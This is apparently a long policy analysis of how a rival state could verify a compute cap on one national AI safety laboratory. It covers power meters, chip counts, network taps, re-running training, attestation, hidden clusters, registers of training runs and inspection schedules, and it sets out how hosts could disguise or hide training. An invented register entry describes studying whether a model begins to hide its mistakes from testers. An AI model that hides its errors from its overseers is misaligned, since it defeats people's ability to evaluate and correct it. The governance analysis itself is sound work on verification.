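A rival may accept the cap in principle but be unable to tell whether the laboratory keeps to it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into two tasks. The first is to confirm that declared computers did what the host said they did. The second is to make sure there are no large undeclared uses of AI chips, either at hidden sites or in unexplained hours at known ones.

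At the example laboratory, which has 20,000 accelerators, a run at the cap of 5 × 10^25 FLOP takes 72 days. The rival will want to know what the chips do for the other 293 days of the year.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could serve both tasks. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. They think any one layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and several together would cover one another's weaknesses. But much of the technology does not exist yet, and they expected a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews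 could start much sooner. Nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal those people are.

### Satellites, chip counts and cameras

A rival can photograph the laboratory from space without permission and use the size of the hall, the cooling plant and the power lines to estimate how many chips the site could support. The example laboratory draws about 28 megawatts with 20,000 accelerators and would draw 7 with 5,000, a difference that should be visible in the equipment outside. Satellite images are available now and reveal nothing the rival couldn't learn anyway. But they cannot show whether a training run stopped on day 72, so Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement.

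Inspectors inside the building can count the accelerators, seal the racks and install cameras to watch the doors. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that states could begin inspections and camera monitoring immediately, whereas most of the other methods they reviewed need years of research. MIRI's *Summary* of their work suggests an arrangement like the START treaties on nuclear weapons. Counting the accelerators reveals the layout of the hall and the type of equipment, but need not reveal the models or the training methods.

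How much a count proves depends on how many accelerators the inspectors find. 5,000 accelerators could do only a quarter more computation in a year than the cap allows, so the rival learns most of what it needs from the count. If the inspectors find 20,000, which could do five times what the cap allows, the rival also needs to know what the chips are doing.

Scher and Thiergart also propose a physical limit that inspectors could check without reading any code. Chips in a large training run must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that run a finished model need to send little more than text. A data centre could divide its accelerators into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. The example laboratory could keep 5,000 accelerators fully connected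 for training and put the other 15,000 into such groups for testing models. Its researchers would have plenty of chips, but the rival would want seals on the cabling, because reconnecting the groups would restore the full cluster.

### What power use reveals

A meter on a power cable provides evidence that doesn't pass through the host's chips or software. Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) reports a test of one on a single accelerator. The test used a Rogowski coil, which fits around a cable and senses the current inside. It recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference.

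Kimpson treated idling and inference as the declared, permitted work and training as prohibited. He fitted a statistical model to the permitted work alone, so he needed no examples of cheating, and anything sufficiently different from that work would raise an alarm. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training he had disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes in which training shared the chip's time with declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

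The method depends on an honest reference recording. When the recording contained no idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the declared idle time, so the fault was obvious. A recording that secretly included training was more dangerous, because the monitor could miss hidden training while raising no alarm on declared work. The rival would have to supervise the recording session closely, and the host might object to that more than to the sensor.

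In a data centre with 20,000 accelerators, one false alarm per accelerator every 8.8 hours would add up to about 2,300 an hour. Software could probably dismiss most of them, because a large training run would trigger thousands of sensors at once, but Kimpson couldn't test this with only one chip. He also didn't test the monitor against an operator who studies it and adapts. The example laboratory, unlike the operator in the experiment, is allowed to train models, so this kind of detector would be most useful during the months when the laboratory says it is only testing them.

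A single meter for the whole building would be cheaper and reveal less. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, which gives the building's power use a recognisable rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated data and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective of the eight disguises they tried escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day their method still caught at least 87% of the runs disguised this way. In small-scale training, that disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. However, they had no measurements from a real facility, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can trigger the detector.

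To check a compute cap, the rival has to know how much computation took place as well as what kind, and power use is a much poorer guide to the amount than to the kind. The energy an operation uses varies with the number format and the chip's settings, so the same electricity use is compatible with very different amounts of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the most hidden computation that could be consistent with a power record, as a share of the machine's full nominal capacity. Their measurements on Nvidia A100 chips gave 116% in the worst case. The share can exceed 100% because chips perform operations faster in some number formats than in the declared one. One deceptive schedule hid at least 41%. The share fell to 5.9% when the verifier could also re-run the declared work, under the tightest restrictions they considered.

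Even 5.9% of a large cluster's computation is a lot. At full nominal speed, 20,000 accelerators could perform 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year. If the same percentage applied to the example laboratory, it could hide up to 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP a year, about three-quarters of the cap. With 5,000 accelerators, it could hide up to 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the cap. Buying fewer chips therefore makes a host's promise easier to check and harder to break quickly.

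### Network records, re-runs and attestation

The data passing between chips is more informative than their power use. A network tap copies this traffic, and analysts can compare it with what the declared work should have produced. But the traffic may contain the model's weights and training data, so no sensible host would let a rival take the recordings away. One solution is to analyse them in a closed cluster that releases only the result of the check. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that most participants at a workshop of about 40 people agreed that this combination of devices and closed cluster should be built first. They were still planning small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts, and had not settled how taps would work where strict security rules require encrypted traffic.

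Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a similar scheme for entire countries. Its first part is special-purpose verification hardware inside data centres. Its second is a mutually verified data centre, whose equipment both sides have examined and which can process each side's secrets without disclosing them to the other. They deliberately made the problem hard, by assuming that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that agreements may cover even secret military uses. They concluded that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today but could do so after five years of serious effort. One civilian laboratory should be easier than that, although the two governments would still have to build a data centre that both trusted. (By contrast, they rate agreements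 to pool resources as verifiable already, which is a point in favour of shared ownership.)

Trusted machines would also let the verifier re-run samples of the laboratory's work. During training, the laboratory saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals and gives the verifier a digital fingerprint of each copy, so that nobody can later alter a copy without detection. The verifier then picks some intervals at random. For each one, the trusted machines load the weights saved at the start, repeat the declared steps and check that the result matches the weights saved at the end.

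Suppose a run at the cap has 10,000 intervals and the laboratory has falsified 1% of them. If the verifier re-runs 300, the probability of catching at least one false interval is about

1 − 0.99^300 = 95%

Those 300 intervals contain 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would keep 1,000 trusted accelerators busy for about six weeks.

Re-running honest work may not give an exact match, because chips sometimes add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, says that a researcher at Harvard has built a prototype that deals with this when a finished model is running. A successful re-run proves only that the declared work took place. To rule out other work, the verifier has to add up all the chip-hours the laboratory has declared and show that too few are left for a violation. Re-running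 is also more dangerous for the host than using a power meter, because the trusted machines need the laboratory's weights, code and data. Scher and Thiergart call the shared infrastructure "a tall order".

Attestation could give similar assurance while exposing less. The chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running, and the verifier checks the signature. Baker and colleagues think that chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any technical method. Some chips can already attest that they have loaded the expected model and that nobody has tampered with the code. But the rival has to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and whoever manages the keys. Beijing might reasonably refuse to rely on an American company's chips for evidence about an American government laboratory. Current attestation also offers limited protection against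 an owner who physically attacks the chip, and it is generally impractical for the largest models.

Cryptographers are working on an alternative that requires no trust in the chip. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation took place as described without revealing anything else about it. Producing one has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than the computation itself, though researchers have narrowed the gap in the past two years. Most of this progress concerns running finished models. A compute cap requires evidence about the computation used in training, which participants at the AViD workshop named as a direction for future research.

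In November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and European researchers. It divides the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats them as complementary. Chip counts and cameras would presumably belong to the first group, zero-knowledge proofs to the second and attesting chips to the third. The researchers stress that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. A rival that wanted to check the cap this year would have to rely mostly on the chip count and cameras, which is another reason for the host to keep the cluster small.

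### Two thousand undeclared accelerators

Instruments at the laboratory would be useless against a second cluster that the host never declared. Suppose it hides 2,000 accelerators of the same type and runs them at 40% utilisation:

2,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^17 FLOP per second

That is about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP a year, half the cap.

| What the hidden cluster might do | FLOP | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
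| Further training of an existing model, at a tenth of the cap | 5 × 10^24 | 72 days |
| A run the size of GPT-4's | 2.1 × 10^25 | 10 months |
| A run at the cap | 5 × 10^25 | 2 years |
| A run the size of Grok 4's | 5 × 10^26 | 20 years |

A cluster of this size would take too long to train a frontier model. It would also add little to the computing power that the host's companies are allowed to own openly, since Colossus 2 alone has about 750 times as much as the cluster. A cap on one laboratory does not restrict those companies, so a government that secretly wanted a very powerful model would have better places to train it.

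The hidden cluster is more worrying when combined with the laboratory. The host could move a finished model there from the declared site, adapt it for military use within weeks and run many copies. If rivals discovered the cluster, they would also have reason to doubt everything else the host had declared. The cluster would matter much more if the limits applied to the whole country. A smaller secret cluster is enough to break a lower cap. Under the 10^24 FLOP ban in MIRI's draft treaty, 2,000 hidden accelerators could complete a forbidden run in about two weeks.

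Such a cluster would be hard to find because it would draw only about 2.8 megawatts, roughly as much as 2,300 American homes, and could fit in an ordinary industrial building. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so the supply chain is relatively easy to watch. They also think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, because distributed training may allow several small sites to work as one large one.

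Tracking chips is difficult even for a government with legal power over the companies that sell them. In July 2026 the US agency that enforces export controls was having serious trouble with its existing checks, largely because of a small budget and outdated technology, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A foreign rival looking for chips inside the United States would have less information, unless the US government agreed to share sales records and let inspectors trace a sample of them.

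Without such records, the rival would depend mainly on people. Somebody has to order the chips, install them and keep them running, and an intelligence agency might recruit that person or intercept their messages. An employee might also come forward out of conscience, if there is a safe way to do so. But 2,000 accelerators require few staff, so there would be few potential informants. The rival would have a much better chance of discovering a cluster ten or a hundred times larger, which it also has more reason to fear.

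### How much checking is enough

None of these methods offers certainty, so a government has to decide how much doubt it can accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) uses the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963 to show that this decision is political. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory. It asked for seven inspections a year, and Khrushchev offered three. The governments, not seismologists, chose these numbers by judging how much uncertainty to accept, knowing that inspections also created opportunities for espionage. They also disagreed about other things, including how inspections would work, and failed to agree on a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required intrusive checks.

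A compute cap would lead to similar bargaining. In the example of the falsified run, 300 re-run intervals give the rival a 95% chance of catching the host, and about 460 would give it 99%. The two governments would have to decide whether the extra four percentage points justify more access to the laboratory's secrets, which is not a statistical question. They would also have to agree on how quickly results must arrive. At full capacity the laboratory performs 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a month, about 40% of the cap, so a monthly report could come too late. Daley points out that a check gives the rival no warning if it exposes a forbidden run only after the model exists and someone has copied it.

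Genuine uncertainty can also be exploited in domestic politics. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes the long dispute over muffled nuclear tests. A state could in theory weaken the seismic signal of a bomb by setting it off inside a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but how much it mattered in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the construction work and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents of a test ban stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and argued that any remaining chance of evasion was enough to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be to hide a test this way and what would happen to a state caught trying.

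The research on power meters could easily produce the same quarrel. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's work on A100 chips gives two figures for the hidden work a meter may miss, 116% and 5.9% of the machine's capacity, and each is correct under its own assumptions. An opponent of the cap could cite the first and a supporter the second. The host and the rival would do better to agree on the assumptions before either has a reason to pick the convenient ones.

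### Joint experiments

Scientists from rival states have sometimes managed to establish such common ground. The Group of Scientific Experts began work in Geneva in 1976, when a comprehensive test ban was still politically out of reach. Seismologists from East and West designed a worldwide monitoring network and tested it by exchanging data in large trials. Many of their ideas went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty two decades later, in 1996. Daley takes this as evidence that technical cooperation can come before political agreement, but he considers twenty years far too long for AI and notes that the group worked within a well-established system of arms control.

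The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a closer parallel, because it concerned a numerical cap. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, and American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. They estimated the size of Soviet explosions from distant seismic signals, whose strength depends on the local rock as well as the bomb. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, first in Nevada and then at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Americans used a cable buried near the bomb, which the shock wave crushed at a speed that indicated the yield. Scientists could then compare this direct measurement with the seismic one. In 1990 the two governments agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty entered into force. The experiment was not the only cause, since relations had improved greatly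 by then, but it gave negotiators shared measurements to work from.

A joint experiment on a compute cap could start with a few dozen accelerators in each country. Engineers from both sides would watch a training run of known size, record its power use and network traffic, and see how closely their estimates matched. The test would also help with the reference recordings that Kimpson's method depends on, because both sides would have seen how the instruments respond to honest work. Daley recommends short cycles of testing, which could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. Shih, Song and colleagues also discuss how to advance research that both countries trust. But participants at Cankaya's workshop found almost no community working on AI treaty verification in China and described the whole field as tiny.

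### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better instruments may make AI agreements harder to reach. He starts from Coe and Vaynman's problem, that access which reveals compliance also reveals secrets, and adds that AI can extract far more from the same data. A series of simple computing totals could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of chip failures could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and publications, even a narrow report might reveal when the next model will be ready. The host also has to consider what better software could extract from stored records years later.

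A worried host will therefore release less data, which leaves the rival more uncertain. Officials and politicians who distrust the deal can cite this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the host's fear of espionage. Daley proposes designing instruments that give the rival its answer without revealing the host's secrets, and that let the host verify what the instruments collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile state, and he expects it to slow the cycle rather than end it.

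Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that states generally benefit from being better able to verify agreements. They cite the new methods for checking missiles that eventually helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. Daley offers no case in which better instruments caused talks to fail, so his argument is more a warning about AI than a finding from history. In his favour, though, an inspector who reads detailed training records can learn how to build better AI, whereas one who counts missiles learns little about how to build better missiles.

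For a single laboratory, the host can keep the risk of revealing sensitive information fairly small. Coarse measurements reveal less to a rival's analysts, so a chip count and one power meter for the whole building may be easier to agree on than network taps, even though they prove less. They may be enough for a lab with 5,000 accelerators, but with 20,000 they leave so much computation unexplained that the rival would have to ask for the intrusive methods as well.

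## Publishing what each training run is for

Power meters and chip counts can show a rival how much computing the laboratory does, but not its purpose. To address the suspicion that the laboratory's models go to soldiers or spies, the host has to explain what each model is for and give outsiders some way to test the explanation.

The laboratory could keep a public register of what each large training run is for. It would file an entry before the run, complete it afterwards and leave both versions online. No government seems to keep such a register for its own laboratory, so these details are a sketch. The closest precedent is the advance notice and yearly reporting that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires.

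### What the laboratory would file

The host first has to decide which runs need an entry. The example laboratory reaches 10^24 FLOP in 35 hours, so a threshold at that level would produce at most about 250 entries a year. Any threshold gives developers a reason to split one large run into several small ones. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect this. The register can also make splitting less useful if it includes a yearly total for all the smaller runs.

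Thirty days before a run, the laboratory would file the research question, the planned computation, any existing model it will build on or use as a teacher, the kinds of data, the expected abilities, the source of the money and who will get the model. Within ninety days after the run ended, it would add the computation used, what the model could do, where the results appeared and who received the model.

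Most of this can be public. Some test results should go only to named states, including the rival, because publishing how well a model helps with weapons could help criminals. The laboratory would keep its code, data and weights to itself. It can publish a digital fingerprint of each withheld document on the day of filing, as it would for saved copies of the weights. Others could then detect later changes to the document, but not whether it was false from the start.

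An entry for the example laboratory, with invented dates and results, might look like this:

| | Filed 30 January 2027 | Filed 15 July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does a model begin to hide its mistakes from testers during pretraining? | Yes, in the last third of pretraining; paper and test data published |
| Computation | 4 × 10^25 FLOP, 58 days on 20,000 accelerators | 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, 62 days; a hardware fault forced the laboratory to repeat four days |
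| Earlier models | None, and no teacher | No change |
| Data | Public web text, licensed books, program code; nothing from military or intelligence sources | No change |
| Abilities | Writes working software; weaker than the best commercial models | As expected, but better at finding security flaws (details for named states only) |
| Funding | Science ministry | No change |
| Users | Laboratory staff; two universities by remote access | Laboratory staff; one university, after the other withdrew |
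| Weights | One site, no outside copies | No change |

The January filing makes the July one more credible. If the laboratory filed only afterwards, it could train a model for any reason and then look for a research question that the model answered. The laboratory also needs to explain the overrun, because 3 × 10^24 FLOP is enough for three runs that would each require an entry.

### Why a stated purpose proves little

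The host could file the same entry for a safety experiment and for a model meant for a military cyber unit, and a rival could not tell from any measurement of the computation which one the run was for.

The line between capabilities work and other work is blurred even for people with no reason to deceive anyone. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define the work that makes AI models more capable, so that companies could agree to do less of it. They concluded that no classification could separate this work perfectly from the rest. They point out that the simplest robust rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They preferred to exempt some activities, partly to leave room for safety research, but when in doubt they chose to count too much rather than too little. A suspicious rival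 has even less reason to be generous and may well apply the simplest rule.

A stated purpose therefore needs support from facts that outsiders can check. Published results are good evidence that the research took place. To study how deception develops, the laboratory must save copies of the model throughout training and test them, and it would be hard to write a convincing paper about those tests without doing the training run. If the laboratory had a duty to publish, as the physics laboratory CERN has, outsiders would notice a missing paper. But a paper cannot rule out a second use, because the host could give the weights to its air force and still publish the research.

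Staff, money and customers are better clues to a second use. Job advertisements and professional profiles show where the researchers came from and where they go next. A published budget shows whether the defence ministry funds the lab, and procurement records may show whether the ministry is a customer. A host could falsify all of this, but it would have to keep the public records consistent with one another and stop a growing number of people from talking.

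What happens to the weights matters most and is the hardest thing to track. The laboratory can log every access and keep the weights on machines with outgoing connections so slow that copying them over the network would take weeks. But a government that owns the building could still send someone in to copy them onto a pocket-sized drive. A rival therefore has less reason to trust the register's entry on where the weights went than any other entry.

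### Accounting for every chip

A laboratory can also account for all its computing at once, which is easier to check than the motive behind a single run. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing among the things that others can verify now or soon. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out such a scheme for AI companies in November 2026. They want companies to slow AI development by moving chips from improving models to other work, and a company's competitors will need some reason to believe it has done so.

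The company would first log every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time and the person responsible. For research jobs, the log would also include the code, the datasets and links to any jobs or AI agents that the job started. It would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and use AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Work that makes models both safer and more capable would count as capabilities work.

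Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the resulting shares, its method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that its outside auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with a company before and after it moves its chips:

| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, including customer data used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
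| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, which is where a cheat would hide capabilities work. It would pick them at random, in proportion to the computing they used, so a large mislabelled project would be more likely to come up than a small one. If 10% of the computing in that group is mislabelled, 30 draws will include some of it with a probability of

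1 − 0.9^30 = 96%

If only 2% is mislabelled, the chance that a mislabelled project appears is 45% for one report but close to 100% over a year of reports. The reader would still have to recognise that the project was mislabelled, and a cheat would write the description to make that difficult.

Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could withstand companies with strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of all computing, it is more than the 4% that their example company at first spends on other research. At the example laboratory, 6% would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP a year, or 22 days of work at full capacity, which is three times the suggested allowance for further training of an existing model. With 5,000 accelerators, it would be 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little less than that allowance. Dean and Larsen published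 quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they are not very confident in any single detail.

By their definition, the run in the sample entry would probably count as capabilities work, because it produces a new general model. It would use 16% of the laboratory's computing for the year. A safety laboratory that reported honestly might have to classify most of its computing as capabilities work, even if all its researchers worked on safety. That would be awkward at home, but the figure would be more useful to a rival than one based on the laboratory's own idea of safety.

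### When a government writes the report

Dean and Larsen's scheme relies on companies' fear of legal penalties. They want companies to report where false statements are punishable, starting with the safety frameworks published under California's SB 53 and moving to financial filings or direct regulation. Chief executives and boards would then check the figures to protect themselves. A government that misled a rival about its national laboratory would face no comparable court. It can choose the auditor, classify the logs and prosecute an employee who talks about them. The AI Futures Project published the scheme on its blog. *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier work from the same group, discusses how its domestic proposals would need to change for an international agreement.

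A rival would want a say in choosing the auditor. It would also want totals as well as shares, because a laboratory that doubled its chips could halve the share it used for capabilities work and still do as much of that work as before. The companies' version treats a defence ministry that pays for access like any other customer, but a rival would want military and intelligence use listed separately. It would also want the random sample to include capabilities projects, because it cares which capabilities the laboratory is working on.

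The two governments might also disagree about how often to publish reports. Even a monthly report could come too late for the rival. The host would prefer fewer reports, because frequent figures reveal more about how the laboratory works.

Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that the auditor must not only check the report but also rule out hidden computing, which would require the same chip tracking as a compute cap.

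### The Biological Weapons Convention's declarations

States have exchanged written declarations about sensitive laboratories since 1987. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. It allows research on vaccines and other defences, and a defensive programme may handle the same germs as an offensive one. Members therefore find it hard to tell what each other's laboratories are for, much as rivals would with a national AI safety lab.

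In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's background document on the Convention (2025), the exchange first covered four subjects, and members widened it to eight in 1991 and reorganised it in 2011. Form A now covers research centres, laboratories and national programmes for biological defence, and Form F covers past offensive and defensive programmes. The other forms cover disease outbreaks, publication policy, legislation and vaccine factories.

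Participation has grown but remains patchy. States filed 106 returns in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), by Richard Guthrie, who follows the treaty's meetings. The BWC Implementation Support Unit had received 108 by 12 September 2025. Even in the record year, about 40% of the Convention's 189 members filed nothing.

Outsiders can read even fewer returns, because the Unit publishes one only if the state consents. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) counts this restricted access among the system's weaknesses, along with low participation, doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate, and how little they have been analysed. Returns that few people study can hardly reassure anyone, so they are weak support for the idea that filing reduces suspicion.

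Guthrie reports broad agreement that the returns also contain too little detail to show whether a state is complying. Members have long discussed improvements, but simpler forms might attract more returns and make each one less useful, while longer forms might do the opposite. An AI register for one laboratory avoids this dilemma because it has only one author, so the host can agree to more detail without persuading 188 other governments to do the same.

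Guthrie sees a benefit inside governments, because ministries that rarely talk to one another have to share information to fill in the forms, and a government may discover work under its own control that it had overlooked. A training register could have the same effect. If an intelligence agency had quietly arranged to use the laboratory's models, the official who had to sign the entry would have a reason to ask about it.

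States disagree about some of the gaps in the forms. Russia wants states to declare factories that make animal vaccines and military biomedical work they carry out abroad. In August 2026 it was still pressing members to consider its proposal on overseas military laboratories, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). By then negotiators had provisionally agreed on about 90% of a report on strengthening the treaty, but they work by consensus, and any member may reopen the agreed parts until the whole report is settled. In December 2025 the annual BWC Meeting of States Parties had failed to agree even on its own programme of work. Negotiators are due to meet again from 7 to 11 December 2026.

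Members last changed the forms in 2011. A register of training runs would be useless if its questions stayed the same for fifteen years, since a form from 2011 would not have asked about teacher models or reinforcement learning. The host and the rival should therefore agree at the outset on a date for revising the questions, and on what happens if they can't agree on the changes.

### What AI developers disclose

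Disclosure laws for AI companies are much newer. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage serious risks and to report safety incidents. A company may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but where it can, it must describe what it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) reviews the law a year after it passed. The law relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and gives government bodies powers to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The review argues that California still has to strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

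The European Union's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content used to train their general-purpose models. In the official template, companies describe broad categories of data and name the main sources, such as large public datasets and the websites they used most, but they don't have to list every source. The data field in the register could require the same level of detail. If the filing was honest, a rival would learn whether the laboratory had used military records, but not how it had selected and cleaned its text.

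Some companies disclose more than the law requires. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its use of computing in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and announced that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company calling computing one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research computing, but *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the figure covers a single week, 13 to 20 July. One week is a poor guide to a year, especially if the company can choose the week, which Dean and Larsen's fortnightly reports would prevent.

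Companies are much less willing to release the evidence behind such figures. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative because it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A host government would have the same reason to withhold evidence, and a stronger one if the reader is a military rival.

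Financial filings, the channel that Dean and Larsen hope to use, also have gaps. Anthropic filed for a share sale in October 2026. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, noted that the company had not disclosed what it pays each of the big cloud providers or yet filed its contracts to buy computing power from them. The regulator can ask for more, but a rival state reading another government's register cannot unless the two governments have agreed that it may.

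METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and whether any finding depended heavily on that material. The register's terms could give the laboratory's auditor the same right, so that a rival would at least know where the gaps were and how much they mattered.

### False, incomplete and vague filings

The first sign of an incomplete register would be a declared total smaller than the amount of computation the laboratory had performed. The example laboratory can perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Suppose its entries and the total for small runs add up to 1.5 × 10^26, but power records show that the accelerators were busy all year. The missing 10^26 FLOP would be enough for two undeclared runs at the cap. The laboratory may have an innocent explanation, such as months of testing finished models, so the register should also include a total for testing.

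A false purpose is harder to detect, and would usually be discovered through a discrepancy between two records. A paper might describe a longer training run than the one in the register. The model might answer questions about naval procedures that appear in no public text, although the entry ruled out military data. A university listed as a user might never have received access. None of these proves a military programme, but each gives the rival a precise question to ask. Detailed filings make such discrepancies possible to find, so a detailed lie is riskier for the host than a vague one.

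A host with something to hide will therefore prefer to be vague, and a rival knows this. If the entry gave the purpose as "general safety research" and the users as "approved partners", no later discovery could contradict it. The rival would learn nothing and might reasonably wonder why the host had avoided specifics. An honest laboratory can also write a vague entry through haste, or because a lawyer has removed anything that might be embarrassing. It would do better to state the specific question the training run is meant to answer and mark the fields it will not fill in, with a reason for each.

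Precise entries will sometimes be wrong, as the sample entry was about computation, users and the model's skill at finding security flaws. If every correction leads to an accusation, the laboratory will soon write less. The host and the rival could agree in advance on a margin, perhaps 10% of the planned computation, within which the laboratory only has to record and explain the change. The sample run, at 7.5% over its plan, would fall within that margin. Adding a new recipient for the weights should never count as a small correction, and the laboratory should have to announce it before the transfer.

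## Admitting foreign observers

The entries in a training register that matter most to a rival are the hardest for it to check: who uses the laboratory's models and where the weights go. A foreign observer in the building can question engineers, compare their answers with the job logs and ask what is behind a locked door. But the observer may also learn how the laboratory trains its models and take that knowledge home. The host therefore has to decide whom to admit, how often, and what the visitors may see, measure, copy and report.

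### Who comes, and how often

The observers could be the rival's own officials, citizens of a neutral state or the staff of an international body. The rival will believe its own officials most readily, but the host will be most reluctant to let them into its server hall. Neutral inspectors are easier to admit, though few neutral states have engineers who would recognise a disguised training run.

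In past treaties, the choice of inspectors depended heavily on how many states had signed. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, draws on an Alva Myrdal Centre (Uppsala University) database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties among many states, institutions supplied the inspectors 47.4% of the time, roughly ten times the bilateral rate. Hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states did when inspecting each other.

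These figures cover what governments agreed to and don't measure which inspectors caught more cheating. Still, a host with one worried rival has plenty of precedent for direct visits, while a host with five might prefer to have one institution inspect the lab than to admit five delegations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also warn that states have tended not to demand a special inspection when the suspected state has a powerful protector. They want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation first.

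Observers can live at the site or visit it. Suppose the laboratory secretly starts a run at its cap of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and inspectors arrive on random dates. If the run lasts *d* days and there are *n* visits a year, the chance that at least one visit falls within the run is

1 − (1 − *d*/365)^*n*

| Visits a year | 20,000 accelerators (72-day run) | 5,000 accelerators (289-day run) |
|---|---|---|
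| 1 | 20% | 79% |
| 3 | 48% | 99% |
| 6 | 73% | Over 99% |
| 12 | 93% | Over 99% |

Three visits a year are almost as good as resident staff with 5,000 accelerators, but with 20,000, even monthly visits miss one run in fourteen. Inspectors in the building may not notice a run either, because engineers can stop it within minutes of hearing that visitors are coming. Short notice therefore helps little unless a power meter has been recording in the meantime.

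### Observers at military exercises

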